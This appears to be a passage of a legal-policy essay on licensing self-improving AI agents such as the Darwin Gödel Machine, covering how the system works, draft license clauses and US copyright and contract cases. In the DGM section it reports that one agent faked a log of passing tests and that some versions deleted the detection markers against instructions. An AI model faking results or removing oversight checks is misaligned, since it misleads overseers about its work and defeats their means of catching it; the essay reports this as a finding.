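The first objection is much weaker for the AI Scientist. Hosseini et al. consider a researcher who gets help with wording, whereas this system can do everything from the idea to the final draft, which a researcher can state in one sentence. Harder cases would arise if a researcher took only an idea or a set of results from the system and wrote the paper by hand. The concern about bias is more serious, because authors who expect reviewers to mark down AI-generated work have a reason to hide that they used AI.

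Even an imperfect disclosure duty would produce some information, because each honest disclosure is a public record that somebody ran the system. Sakana gets that record without inspecting anyone's computer. McDuff and colleagues argue that the field needs new tools to track both the adoption of use restrictions and compliance with them.

The license for a self-improving agent could borrow this idea by requiring anyone who publishes results from the agent to state whether the run was isolated and who approved the changes. Editors and readers would notice if the statement was missing, but they could not easily tell whether it was true. The requirement would also not cover unpublished runs, and a company that builds a stronger successor for its own use may well prefer to keep the work secret.

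## The Darwin Gödel Machine: whether a license follows code that rewrites itself

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI released the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025. It repeatedly edits its own scaffold, whereas the AI Scientist usually edits the code of its experiments. A late version of the DGM might therefore contain little of the code its developers wrote. If they had released it under a license that restricted self-improvement, someone with a late version could argue that the license no longer applied.

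### How the system works

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the idea to 2003 and describes it as a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for almost all real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The agent changes its code, and a benchmark measures how well the new version writes code.

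A run starts with one simple agent. It has a language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, which grows as the program repeats four steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The program draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. *Rewrite it.* A separate language model reads the parent's log from a task it failed and proposes one improvement. The parent makes that change in its own code, which produces a child.
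3. *Test the child.* The child attempts ten programming tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents then get another 140.
4. *Store it.* A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program discards the rest.

In the first step, an agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children has the weight w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))). An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so it is still selected occasionally. This proved useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

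In the 2025 experiments, 80 rounds raised the score from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying language models stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold. The leading hand-designed open-source agent scored 51 percent on the same SWE-bench tasks.

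Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. The SWE-bench score reached only 39 percent when the original agent did all the rewriting, and 23 percent when the program kept no archive and always built on the newest working agent. Both self-modification and the archive therefore seem to help, but the team reports repeat runs only on Polyglot, so luck may account for some of the difference on SWE-bench.

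The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly in language model fees. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench but only $5 on Polyglot, so a hobbyist could afford a run on Polyglot.

The team ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, and found no malicious behavior. But Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent faked a log showing that it had run its tests and passed them. When the team had the system work on this problem, some versions deleted the markers the team used to detect faked logs, despite explicit instructions not to.

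Neither of the two draft clauses on self-improvement quite fits this system. Draft A covers an agent that "keeps the changes that score better", but DGM stores working agents regardless of their scores. Draft B covers DGM because each child can make more changes without a person starting it. However, its isolation rule allows a connection only to the provider of the agent's language model. The SWE-bench run used models from two companies, and the agents could install packages from a mirror, so even this fairly careful experiment would have breached the rule. A better draft would permit connections to a short list of named services.

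### Later systems and their licenses

Other developers have since built on the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two such systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. In March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extended DGM in *HyperAgents* so that the agent can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. They tested it on coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics.

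DGM's own license is hard to establish. Its developers describe the code as open-sourced, but no license appears in the README for *Darwin Gödel Machine* or in the sidebar of an August 2026 copy of the repository's page. An April 2026 copy of a fork by the user VincentArak has a "License" entry in its sidebar, but the entry doesn't name the license. Both pages show five commits, or saved sets of changes, so the fork's owner has probably added nothing and the license probably came from the original. An ordinary open-source license seems most likely. According to SourcePulse's automated project summary, *dgm by jennyzzt*, anyone planning commercial use would need to clarify the terms.

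The uncertainty extends to code that other people have built on DGM. The README for *The Huxley-Gödel Machine* includes a thank-you to DGM's developers for publishing the code that the project builds on. Publication alone would not have given anyone permission to build on that code, so the project's right to use it depends on whatever license DGM has.

Licenses for other public code of this kind vary:

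| Code | What it improves | License | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | Its own scaffold and its method of rewriting | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No commercial use |
| OpenEvolve | Programs that a user supplies | Unconfirmed, described as open source | Probably none |
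| ShinkaEvolve | Programs that a user supplies | Apache 2.0 | None |
| autoresearch | The training of a small language model | MIT | None |

Only one of the six, HyperAgents, is known to restrict use. The current version of the AI Scientist, whose license requires disclosure, would be another.

The README in a fork of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' HyperAgents code gives the license as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons license that bars commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Like a research-only license, it would stop a company from selling a HyperAgents descendant but would not prevent a reckless experiment at a university. Meta nevertheless lists the project under the heading "Open source", so a developer's use of that label is weak evidence that a license has no restrictions. The entry for *OpenEvolve*, whose package page also calls it open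 source, is therefore only "probably none".

The other two entries are more certain. Sakana AI offers all of ShinkaEvolve's code under Apache 2.0, and SourcePulse's *autoresearch by karpathy* lists Karpathy's program under MIT. RepoPilot, another automated service, advises adding a license file to autoresearch, which suggests it did not find one. Both services could be right if the README names the license but the repository has no separate license file.

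### How much original text survives

Suppose a developer releases a 2,000-line agent under a license with a clause like draft B, and each generation of the agent rewrites 5 percent of the code. Assume the program stays the same length and new lines never reproduce old ones. How much of the original text remains then depends on which lines the agent rewrites.

If an agent starts with 2,000 lines of code and rewrites 100 at random each generation, each original line has a 95 percent chance of surviving a generation, so the expected share of original text after n generations is 0.95 to the power n. If the agent rewrites only lines that it hasn't changed before, no original lines remain after 20 generations. If it keeps revising the same 100 lines, the other 1,900 survive indefinitely.

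| Generations | Random lines | Untouched lines only | Same lines each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 50% | 95% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 0% | 95% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 0% | 95% |

If the rewriting were random, about 33 of the 2,000 original lines would remain after 80 generations. Real rewriting is unlikely to be random, because an agent tends to return to the parts that limit its score and leave the rest alone. That would preserve more of the original code than random rewriting would.

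The DGM experiment ran for 80 rounds and produced one agent in each, but the agents form a branching tree and only about half of them could still edit code, so no lineage came close to 80 generations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues print the six changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent. If each generation randomly rewrote 5 percent of the text, 73.5 percent of the original would remain after six generations.

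The six changes also mostly added code. One let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and another made it summarize a conversation that had grown too long. Others made it produce several solutions to a task and choose the best. Only a few removed much code, such as the one that replaced the tool for overwriting whole files with a tool for replacing a single passage.

Adding code lowers the original's percentage of the program even when none of the original is lost, which makes the percentage misleading. Suppose each generation adds 5 percent to the program's length and deletes nothing. After 80 generations, the program has about 99,000 lines. All 2,000 original lines are still there, but they make up only 2 percent of the program, almost the same share as in the random case. A license that stopped applying when the original fell below, say, 5 percent of the code would treat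 the two programs alike, although one contains a complete copy of the licensed work.

### When a descendant is a derivative work

US courts ask whether someone copied protected expression from the original and whether the result is substantially similar to it. They do not use a percentage. For software, many courts first set aside the parts that copyright does not protect, such as standard programming techniques and code that efficiency largely dictates, and then compare what is left. A court would care much more about the 33 surviving lines if they were an unusual piece of design that took the developer weeks than if they were a list of the standard libraries the program loads.

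A program can also remain similar to the original after every line has changed. The statutory definition of a derivative work includes translations, so a Rust translation of a Python program can still be derivative. A court may also compare how the programs are divided into parts and how those parts fit together. The best DGM agent still has the original's main class and entry point, because each child starts as a copy of its parent. An agent that rewrote every line of its code but kept this organization could remain a derivative work, though a simple scaffold may have little organization that is original enough to protect.

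*Computer Associates v. Altai*, a federal appeals case from 1992, shows how a rewrite can avoid infringement. A programmer had copied about 30 percent of Altai's program from a competitor's code, and Altai had to pay damages for that version. Altai then assigned other programmers to replace the copied parts without looking at the competitor's code. The court held that the new version was not substantially similar, even though it did the same job.

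AI makes this kind of rewrite much less work. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* describes the usual method, in which one AI session writes a specification from the original code and another writes a new program from the specification alone. The maintainers of chardet, a Python library, used Claude Code to rewrite it and moved it from a copyleft license to MIT. The original author saw this as a possible license violation. No court has ruled on whether such a rewrite removes the old license.

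DGM does the opposite of a clean-room rewrite, because every parent agent reads the code it is changing. The archive also records each step from the first agent to the last. A licensor with the archive could easily prove that a descendant came from the licensed code, and would then have to prove only that enough protected expression remained. But the experimenters would normally have the archive and might keep it private.

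12 Grams of Carbon also proposes a remedy, the Ship of Theseus License, which is a short addition to a project's existing license. Under this addition, software counts as a derivative work if someone used an AI tool to make it functionally equivalent to the original, even if the two share no code. This probably claims too much, because a licensor cannot expand copyright by redefining "derivative work". The definition might still have some effect as a contract with people who accepted it.

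Whether the last generation is still a derivative work may hardly matter for people who run the whole lineage, because they start with the licensed agent and the first few generations are plainly derivative works. If they let the agent rewrite itself on a machine with open internet access, they breach a clause like draft B on the first night, long before the original text has disappeared. They also keep using the program that manages the archive and chooses the parents. In DGM, the agents cannot modify that program, so it is still the developers' code after 80 rounds.

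The question matters more for someone who receives only a late descendant. Suppose a lab posts its eightieth-generation agent without the license, and a stranger downloads it and runs it with a newly written archive program. If the agent no longer contains enough of the original's expression, the stranger needs no permission from the original developer, who then can't use copyright to enforce the clause. A flow-down requirement helps only if the lab complies.

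### Who owns the code an agent writes

The licensor's position also depends on who wrote the new lines. US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a district judge agreed in 2023, and a federal appeals court affirmed in 2025. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to a CNBC report that 12 Grams of Carbon quotes.

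Thaler disclaimed any creative part in the picture, whereas most people who program with AI contribute something. For such mixed cases, the Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyright and AI that a person can own the expression they wrote and any creative arrangement or modification they made of AI output. It also concluded that prompts alone generally do not give the user enough control to count as the author. The Office would decide each case on its facts.

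DGM is closer to Thaler's case than to ordinary programming with an AI assistant. People wrote the first agent and the prompts, but the main prompt asked only for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability. One language model chose the improvement and another wrote the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the process as "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention", which would make it harder for anyone to claim later that they authored the changes.

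On this view, much of a late descendant has no owner. In the random case, the licensor could own at most the expression in about 33 lines, plus any original structure that survived. Nobody, not even the lab that ran the agent, would own the other 1,967 lines. If the agent only adds code, the licensor would still own the first 2,000 lines, and roughly 97,000 would have no owner.

This does not free the descendant from the original license. A program can infringe by copying an older one even if copyright protects nothing new in it. A stranger could not lawfully distribute the 99,000-line program without permission for the 2,000 lines of original code in it. But the stranger could reuse any part the agent wrote, such as the function that summarizes long conversations, provided that part did not copy the original code. The licensor therefore has the least control over the parts the agent added,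 which may well be the most valuable.

Human review would not necessarily change this. Draft A requires a person to approve each change, but approving code that an agent wrote does not make someone its author. A programmer who substantially reworked the agent's changes would have a better claim to authorship, but that claim would belong to the programmer or an employer. The original licensor would gain nothing from it unless the license or another agreement transferred the rights. The licensor could still try to enforce the license as a promise against the person who agreed to it, because that does not depend in the same way on who owns each line.

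### Writing the loop afresh

Even a license that followed every descendant would not cover the method, because copyright protects the code as written and not the process it carries out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues publish the steps of the loop and the formula for choosing parents, so a programmer or a coding agent could write a new version from the paper alone. The programmer would have to avoid copying protected text, including the longer prompts, but could use the archive, the selection rule and the tests. The programmer could then release the new program under any license or run it privately without one.

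## Jacobsen v. Katzer and MDY v. Blizzard: when breaking a use clause is infringement

Breaking a use clause does not necessarily infringe copyright, even if a rewritten agent still contains plenty of the licensed code. It depends on whether the clause is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission, so a user who breaks it copies or adapts the code without permission. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. The difference affects whom the licensor can sue, how much money is at stake, and how likely a court is to order the user to stop.

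Two US appeals courts have applied the distinction between conditions and covenants to software licenses. In 2008 the Federal Circuit treated the crediting rules in an open-source license as conditions, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit treated a game company's ban on bots as a covenant. A ban on self-improvement runs resembles both clauses in some respects.

### Free code for model trains

Robert Jacobsen led JMRI, a volunteer project whose free program DecoderPro lets model train hobbyists program the chips that control their trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, which Katzer admitted included modified portions of DecoderPro. JMRI had released its files under the Artistic License, an open-source license with rules about crediting the source and marking changes. Katzer's program left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the license, the origin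 of the files and any description of the changes.

Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop during the lawsuit. The district court refused in 2007. It reasoned that the license was "intentionally broad", so leaving out the credits was at most a breach of contract.

The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (Hochberg, 2008), relying first on the license's wording. The license calls its terms "conditions" and allows users to copy, modify and distribute the software "provided that" they mark each changed file and take one of four further steps, such as publishing the changes or keeping the modified program inside their own organization. Under California contract law, "provided that" usually creates a condition.

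Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect because the code was free. Hochberg answered that developers can gain reputation, market share and free improvements by giving code away. Credits and change notices lead users back to the original project, where some may contribute, and courts will enforce terms that protect this benefit. An owner may therefore allow some modifications and withhold permission for others.

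### A bot for World of Warcraft

Blizzard Entertainment runs World of Warcraft, an online game that then had ten million subscribers. Michael Donnelly, a player and programmer, wrote Glider, a bot that plays the early levels by moving the mouse and pressing keys while the player does something else. His company, MDY Industries, had sold 120,000 licenses for $3.5 million by September 2008. Blizzard said it was spending $940,000 a year responding to complaints about bots.

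Every player had to accept Blizzard's terms of use, which included a list of prohibitions beginning "You agree that you will not". The list barred "cheats, bots" and other software designed to modify the game. Blizzard argued that a player who ran Glider went outside the license. A computer copies a program into memory to run it, so by Blizzard's reasoning each session with Glider produced an infringing copy of the game, and MDY was liable for helping. The district court agreed. Its $6.5 million judgment also covered a claim about evading Blizzard's bot detection.

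In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright claim. The bot ban was in a section titled "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in that section made the license depend on obeying the ban. Courts dislike conditions because a person who breaks one can lose everything they had under the agreement, so courts read an ambiguous term as a covenant where possible.

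Clearer wording would not have saved Blizzard, because Callahan also required a link (a "nexus") between the breach and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which are to copy, adapt, distribute, publicly perform and publicly display the work. Callahan borrowed an earlier case's example of a license that allows one copy of a book but forbids the licensee to read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads all of it only breaches the contract, because copyright includes no right to control reading.

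Glider neither changed nor copied the game's software, so its users broke Blizzard's terms without infringing its copyright. Callahan rejected the idea that the copy in memory turned this breach into infringement. Every use of a program involves such a copy, so a software company could otherwise turn any behavior it disliked into infringement simply by forbidding it. The opinion leaves room for one exception, a licensee who stops paying.

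Blizzard did win on one point, under a separate law against circumventing access controls. It had built Warden, a program that scanned players' computers and disconnected those using bots, and MDY had redesigned Glider to avoid detection. The court held that selling a tool to get past Warden violated this law, but only for the live game on Blizzard's servers. Players could read the code on their own computers without connecting, so Warden did not control access to it. Users can also read a downloaded agent scaffold without connecting to a server, so this law would be more useful to a company that runs an agent or a model as an online service.

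### Applying the two tests to an agent

The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because the terms in Jacobsen governed how people modified and distributed the code and so would also have met MDY's nexus requirement. Both courts applied Ninth Circuit law. The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, heard Jacobsen only because the plaintiff had also challenged one of Katzer's patents. Where the decisions differ, trial courts in California and the other western states must follow MDY. To sue there for copyright infringement, a licensor therefore needs a clause that is worded as a condition and also concerns an exclusive right.

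The wording of the RAIL Initiative's source code license is weak because its "You agree that" matches Blizzard's. Newer RAIL texts, which make the grant conditional, should do better. But a ban on surveillance has little connection to copyright however it is worded, because an agent that picks faces out of a crowd copies no more of the licensed code than one that sorts vacation photos.

A ban on self-rewriting has a much stronger link to copyright, because self-rewriting means copying and adapting the code. Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an altered copy of its parent. Similarly, Callahan notes that Blizzard's terms also banned derivative works, and that a player who broke that ban would have infringed copyright.

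Even so, the wording can defeat the claim. Sun Microsystems licensed Microsoft to adapt its software and required the adapted versions to work with other Sun products. Although this rule governed derivative works, a court held in 2000 that it was only a covenant, because the license did not specifically depend on compliance. Drafts A and B both say "You will not use the Software", so they would probably fail for the same reason. The following version uses the wording that worked for Jacobsen and allows connections to several named services, which the Darwin Gödel Machine needed.

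> **Illustrative draft C.** You may copy and modify the Software provided that, in any run where a modified version makes further modifications without a person starting it, (a) every version runs on a machine that can connect only to the services named in Appendix 1 and (b) a person reads the changes before any version runs elsewhere. This license does not permit copying or modifying the Software in any such run that does not meet both (a) and (b).

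Draft C also has a weakness. A careful run and a reckless one adapt the code in the same way and differ only in whether they have an internet connection, which copyright does not cover. A user could therefore compare the clause to the ban on bots. The licensor could answer with an older case that Callahan cites, in which a hotel had a license to perform music in public but not with accompanying visuals. The hotel performed the music with representations of movie scenes, and the court found infringement. Draft C likewise permits only one manner of adapting the code, as the hotel's license permitted only one manner of performing the music.

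The licensor probably has the stronger argument, since Blizzard objected to something that happened alongside the copying, not to how the copying was done. Still, the safest clause for a copyright claim would be a flat ban on self-rewriting, like the one ccBT's license contains by accident. That ban would also forbid the careful run, so a developer has to choose between a clause that is easy to enforce and one that targets the danger.

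Infringement is harder to show when an agent designs and trains a separate model as its successor, because the agent may never copy or alter its own scaffold beyond loading it into memory. A program like autoresearch is a partial exception, since the agent edits the training file that came with the licensed code.

| What the clause forbids | Does the activity copy or adapt the licensed code? | Likely claim if the clause is a condition |
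|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Only in memory | Contract |
| Any self-rewriting | Yes, in every generation | Copyright |
| Self-rewriting on an open network | Yes, but the network makes it a breach | Copyright, with a real dispute |
| Training a separate successor | Usually only in memory | Contract |
| Training with a modified copy of the licensed training file | Yes | Copyright |

### The right to adapt a program you own

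Even a well-drafted condition may fail if the user didn't need permission to copy or adapt the program. Section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy or adaptation as "an essential step" in using the program with a machine, provided the new version is used "in no other manner". If this covers an agent's rewrites, the university group that ran its agent overnight could keep them all without relying on the license.

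The defense belongs to owners of copies, and Congress chose the word "owner" deliberately. The commission that drafted the section proposed to protect any "rightful possessor" of a copy (Digital Law Online reproduces the text), which would have given licensees the defense too. Congress changed this to "owner" when it enacted the section in 1980. *Software Users' Rights* (1985) identifies this as the only significant change.

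The Ninth Circuit treats a user as a licensee if the copyright owner says the user is getting a license, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on use. World of Warcraft players were licensees under this test. They could transfer the game only if they handed over the original packaging, deleted all their own copies, and found a recipient who accepted the terms.

OpenRAIL users clearly meet the first and third requirements, but the second is doubtful. They may give copies to anyone if they pass on the use restrictions. A court could call that condition a significant restriction, or it could decide that people who may keep the code forever and share it freely own their copies. The license's openness therefore helps the user's defense, which would be weaker under a plain RAIL that barred redistribution.

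An owner would still have to show that the rewriting was "an essential step". In Krause v. Titleserv (2005), the Second Circuit read those words broadly, allowing a company to fix bugs in programs it owned and add features to them for its own use. An agent's improvements to itself could qualify on that reading. The licensor would reply that the agent can run without rewriting itself, although that argument is weaker for a program whose purpose is to rewrite itself. The licensor could add that an archive of dozens of descendants is far more than anyone needs to run one program. The defense also covers only the owner's own use, so a lab that published the agent's descendants would lose it.

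Fair use is a less promising defense. It allows some unlicensed copying, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market. A university would argue that it used the code for research and that the author lost no sales. In Google v. Oracle, the Supreme Court in 2021 also allowed Google to reuse about 11,500 lines of code that programmers needed for a new platform. But the self-improvement run starts from the entire program and uses it for its intended purpose. Copying for research isn't automatically fair use either. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their work.

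An overly broad clause could also give defendants a copyright misuse defense, under which a court refuses to enforce a copyright while its owner abuses it. Callahan did not need to decide whether Blizzard had misused its copyright. In an earlier case, Lasercomb v. Reynolds, an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program because its license had barred licensees from developing competing software for 99 years. A clause that banned licensees from building any self-improving agent, even from scratch, might raise the same problem. Draft C avoids this problem because it restricts only the licensed code.

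### The contract route

If the clause is a covenant, the licensor can sue for breach of contract, but has to show that the user agreed to it. World of Warcraft players clicked to accept Blizzard's terms on several occasions. Someone who downloads an agent from GitHub usually doesn't click to accept any terms, and may never open the LICENSE file that contains them.

Courts mainly ask whether the user had fair notice. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), people had downloaded a free program from a page that showed the license terms only if they scrolled past the download button. The Second Circuit held that they had not agreed to the terms. A programmer would find it harder to claim surprise, especially if the project's front page names the license. In Artifex v. Hancom (2017), a California court let a contract claim over the GPL go forward against a company that had used the code and publicly said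 it was doing so under that license.

An agent may also download the code, as the university group's agent did when it installed packages overnight. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed what it did. The group could therefore have accepted a license that no human saw.

A user who denies having assented to the license generally has no permission to copy or adapt the code, apart from what GitHub's terms or a defense such as section 117 provides. Denying assent works best against a pure use restriction, such as the ban on surveillance, which the licensor can enforce only through contract.

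Contracts also bind only the people who make them. In the leading case, ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a customer bought a phone directory on disk and put its listings online, although the license in the package allowed only noncommercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license, holding that federal copyright law did not preempt (override) the contract claim because a copyright binds everyone, while strangers to a contract "may do as they please". Callahan followed this reasoning and listed similar decisions from three other circuits.

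Other courts are more willing to hold that copyright law preempts a contract claim. The Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright's exclusive rights, and in Wrench v. Taco Bell (2001) the Sixth Circuit reasoned that this rule covers a bare promise not to copy a work. The lyrics site Genius lost on this ground in 2022 after it accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009), after the case returned from the Federal Circuit, the Northern District of California dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim, partly because it covered the same copying, distribution and adaptation as his copyright claim, but gave him permission to revise it.

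Preemption poses little risk to a surveillance ban, because watching people has no equivalent among copyright's exclusive rights. The risk is greater for a ban on self-rewriting. Suppose a developer adds one to the old RAIL source code license, which uses the wording "You agree that". A court might hold that the clause is a covenant, so breaching it is not infringement. It might then hold that a promise not to adapt the code is equivalent to copyright, so federal law preempts the contract claim too, leaving the licensor with neither claim. A court might well look for a way around such an odd result, but wording the clause as a condition is a simple way to reduce the risk.

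The distinction between breach of contract and infringement is less dangerous for licensors under European law. Free Mobile, a French phone company, licensed a program from IT Development, which accused it of altering the source code in breach of the license. French law traditionally keeps contract and infringement claims apart. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that breaking a license clause about the owner's intellectual property rights counts as infringement under the EU's enforcement rules. The owner must therefore receive the protections those rules guarantee, whether national law treats the claim as contract or infringement. A ban on self-rewriting fits the court's description of such a clause well, but a ban on surveillance may not. EU law also lets lawful users adapt a program as needed for its intended purpose, though a specific contract term can narrow that right.

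### What a successful licensor could recover

McDuff and colleagues list an injunction and money damages as the penalties for violating a license like RAIL. Jacobsen had trouble getting either, even after winning the appeal.

In January 2009 the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction. Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer Open Source Licensor Prevails on Summary Judgment Motions* (2010) explains that the Supreme Court had just raised the standard, so Jacobsen now had to prove that serious harm was likely. In the order, quoted in LWN's *No preliminary injunction in the Jacobsen case* (2009), the judge wrote that Jacobsen had "failed to proffer any evidence of any specific and actual harm".

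This standard is awkward for a safety clause, because the person asking for the injunction must be the one likely to suffer harm, and if an agent escapes from a test machine, most of the victims will be strangers. The judge also considers the public interest, but as an additional requirement, not a substitute for harm to the person asking. The licensor could argue that a disaster involving the agent would ruin its author's reputation, since Hochberg accepted reputation as one of the benefits of publishing free code.

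Contract damages were also difficult to establish, because a contract claim normally recovers the loss that the breach caused, and Jacobsen had been giving the files away. Both sides told the Federal Circuit that there might be no way to calculate them. Under copyright law, the owner can recover the infringer's profits as well as actual losses. In December 2009, in a second order titled *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009), the trial judge found Katzer liable for infringement, accepted that free code could have a monetary value, and left the amount of damages for trial.

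Jacobsen's side had a figure ready. Einhorn (2008), in *Expert Report of Michael A. Einhorn*, estimated what Katzer would have had to pay freelance programmers to write the files:

| Method | Hours | Value at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the volunteers | 1,530 | $153,000 |
| Typical hours for each kind of file | 1,576 | $157,600 |
| Number of new lines, at five minutes each | 1,548 | $154,800 |

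Under the third method, the 2,000-line agent from the earlier example is worth about $16,700. A defendant today would argue that a coding agent could write something similar for far less. Damages based on what the user saved by copying fall as AI makes programming cheaper, however dangerous the experiment was.

Statutory damages avoid this problem because the owner needn't prove a loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Because damages are counted per work, an agent that produced eighty infringing versions of one program would normally lead to one award. To qualify for statutory damages or attorneys' fees, the owner must have registered the program with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. Jacobsen registered too late to recover either, according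 to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. The owner of a US work also needs a registration to sue for infringement. A developer who hopes to enforce a use clause should therefore register the code when publishing it.

The two kinds of claim compare as follows:

| | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Anyone who copies or adapts without permission | People who accepted the license |
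| Money | Losses and profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work | Usually the licensor's loss, which may be close to zero |
| Order to stop | Possible, if the licensor proves likely harm | Possible, but harder to get |
| Registration | Necessary for US works | Unnecessary |

Jacobsen and Katzer settled in February 2010, a few months before the trial date. According to JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010), Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 over 18 months, significantly less than the project's costs over six years. More than a hundred people had donated to help.

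Katzer also accepted a permanent injunction against copying, modifying or distributing anything from JMRI. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2010) extends this to the "functions, methods, algorithms, or techniques" in the project's code, which copyright alone would not protect. A settlement over a self-improving agent could likewise stop a defendant from writing the same loop afresh, but the defendant would have to agree, and it would bind no one else. It would also come long after an overnight experiment had ended, since Jacobsen's case took about four years.

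### Clauses without a precedent

Jacobsen dealt with credits and change notices, and MDY with cheating at a game. Neither decision concerned a RAIL or any other license that forbids uses on ethical grounds. They indicate the questions a court would ask about an ethical clause, but they do not settle the answers.

The lack of a precedent would not make such a clause invalid. Courts decide only the disputes that people bring, and most license disputes end in compliance, a settlement or no lawsuit. By the time of the Jacobsen appeal, people had released close to 100 million works under Creative Commons licenses by some estimates, and open-source licenses already covered Linux and Firefox. Yet Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer District Court Again Denies Preliminary Injunction* (2009) still called the appeal ruling groundbreaking. The wording of the Artistic License had not changed, but a trial judge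 had read its terms as a covenant, and a year later three appeals judges read them as conditions.

When *Jacobsen v. Katzer* settled, Proskauer's *Landmark Open Source Lawsuit Ends with Settlement* (2010) predicted that courts in other open-source cases were unlikely to question the ruling's reasoning for some time, because such lawsuits were rare. Ten months later the Ninth Circuit announced the nexus requirement in a case about commercial software, and anyone relying on an open license in California had to meet a second test. A future ruling on a RAIL could leave as much unsettled as *Jacobsen* did. Even if a court refused to treat a surveillance ban as a condition because surveillance involves no exclusive right, a ban on self-rewriting could still count as one.

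## Neo4j v. PureThink and SFC v. Vizio: who can remove a clause and who can enforce it

A well-worded license condition achieves little if the next developer may lawfully delete it, or if nobody with the right to sue wants to do so. Two California lawsuits involve these problems. In Neo4j v. PureThink, a firm removed a restriction from a database's license and argued that the license allowed this. In Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio, a nonprofit that bought a television is trying to enforce a license on code that other people wrote.

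### Removing the Commons Clause

Neo4j makes a database that stores information as a network of linked items. In 2018 it offered its Enterprise Edition under the GNU Affero GPL (AGPL) plus the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software, or services that consist mainly of it. PureThink, a firm founded by John Mark Suhy, had dealt in the Enterprise Edition as Neo4j's partner, according to 박 (2024), in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC*. After the partnership ended, Suhy helped produce and promote a fork, ONgDB, whose license files contained the AGPL without the Commons Clause. Neo4j sued in 2018, according to Socket.

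PureThink relied on section 7 of the AGPL. Under that section, if a program comes with the AGPL "along with a term that is a further restriction", the recipient "may remove that term". The Free Software Foundation quoted this sentence in an email about the case.

The federal district court rejected this defense. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, that "you" in the AGPL means the person receiving the license. The license's rules against further restrictions therefore bind recipients and leave the copyright owner free to license its own work on any terms. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit accepted this reading when it upheld a preliminary injunction over the advertising of ONgDB. It held that calling ONgDB a "free and open-source" version of Neo4j's product was false, because section 7 let recipients remove only restrictions that an earlier recipient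 had added. The licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2022) points out that the decision is unpublished and sets no precedent.

PureThink has a good argument from the text, since section 7 covers the program "as you received it" without specifying who added the restriction. In a brief supporting PureThink's side, the Software Freedom Conservancy argues that section 7 gives recipients an absolute right, and that Neo4j chose to adopt the whole AGPL and is bound by that choice. But judges try to give every term of a contract some effect, which favors the court's reading. Under PureThink's reading, the Commons Clause would have no effect, because every customer could delete it. Under the court's reading, section 7 still lets people delete restrictions that a middleman added.

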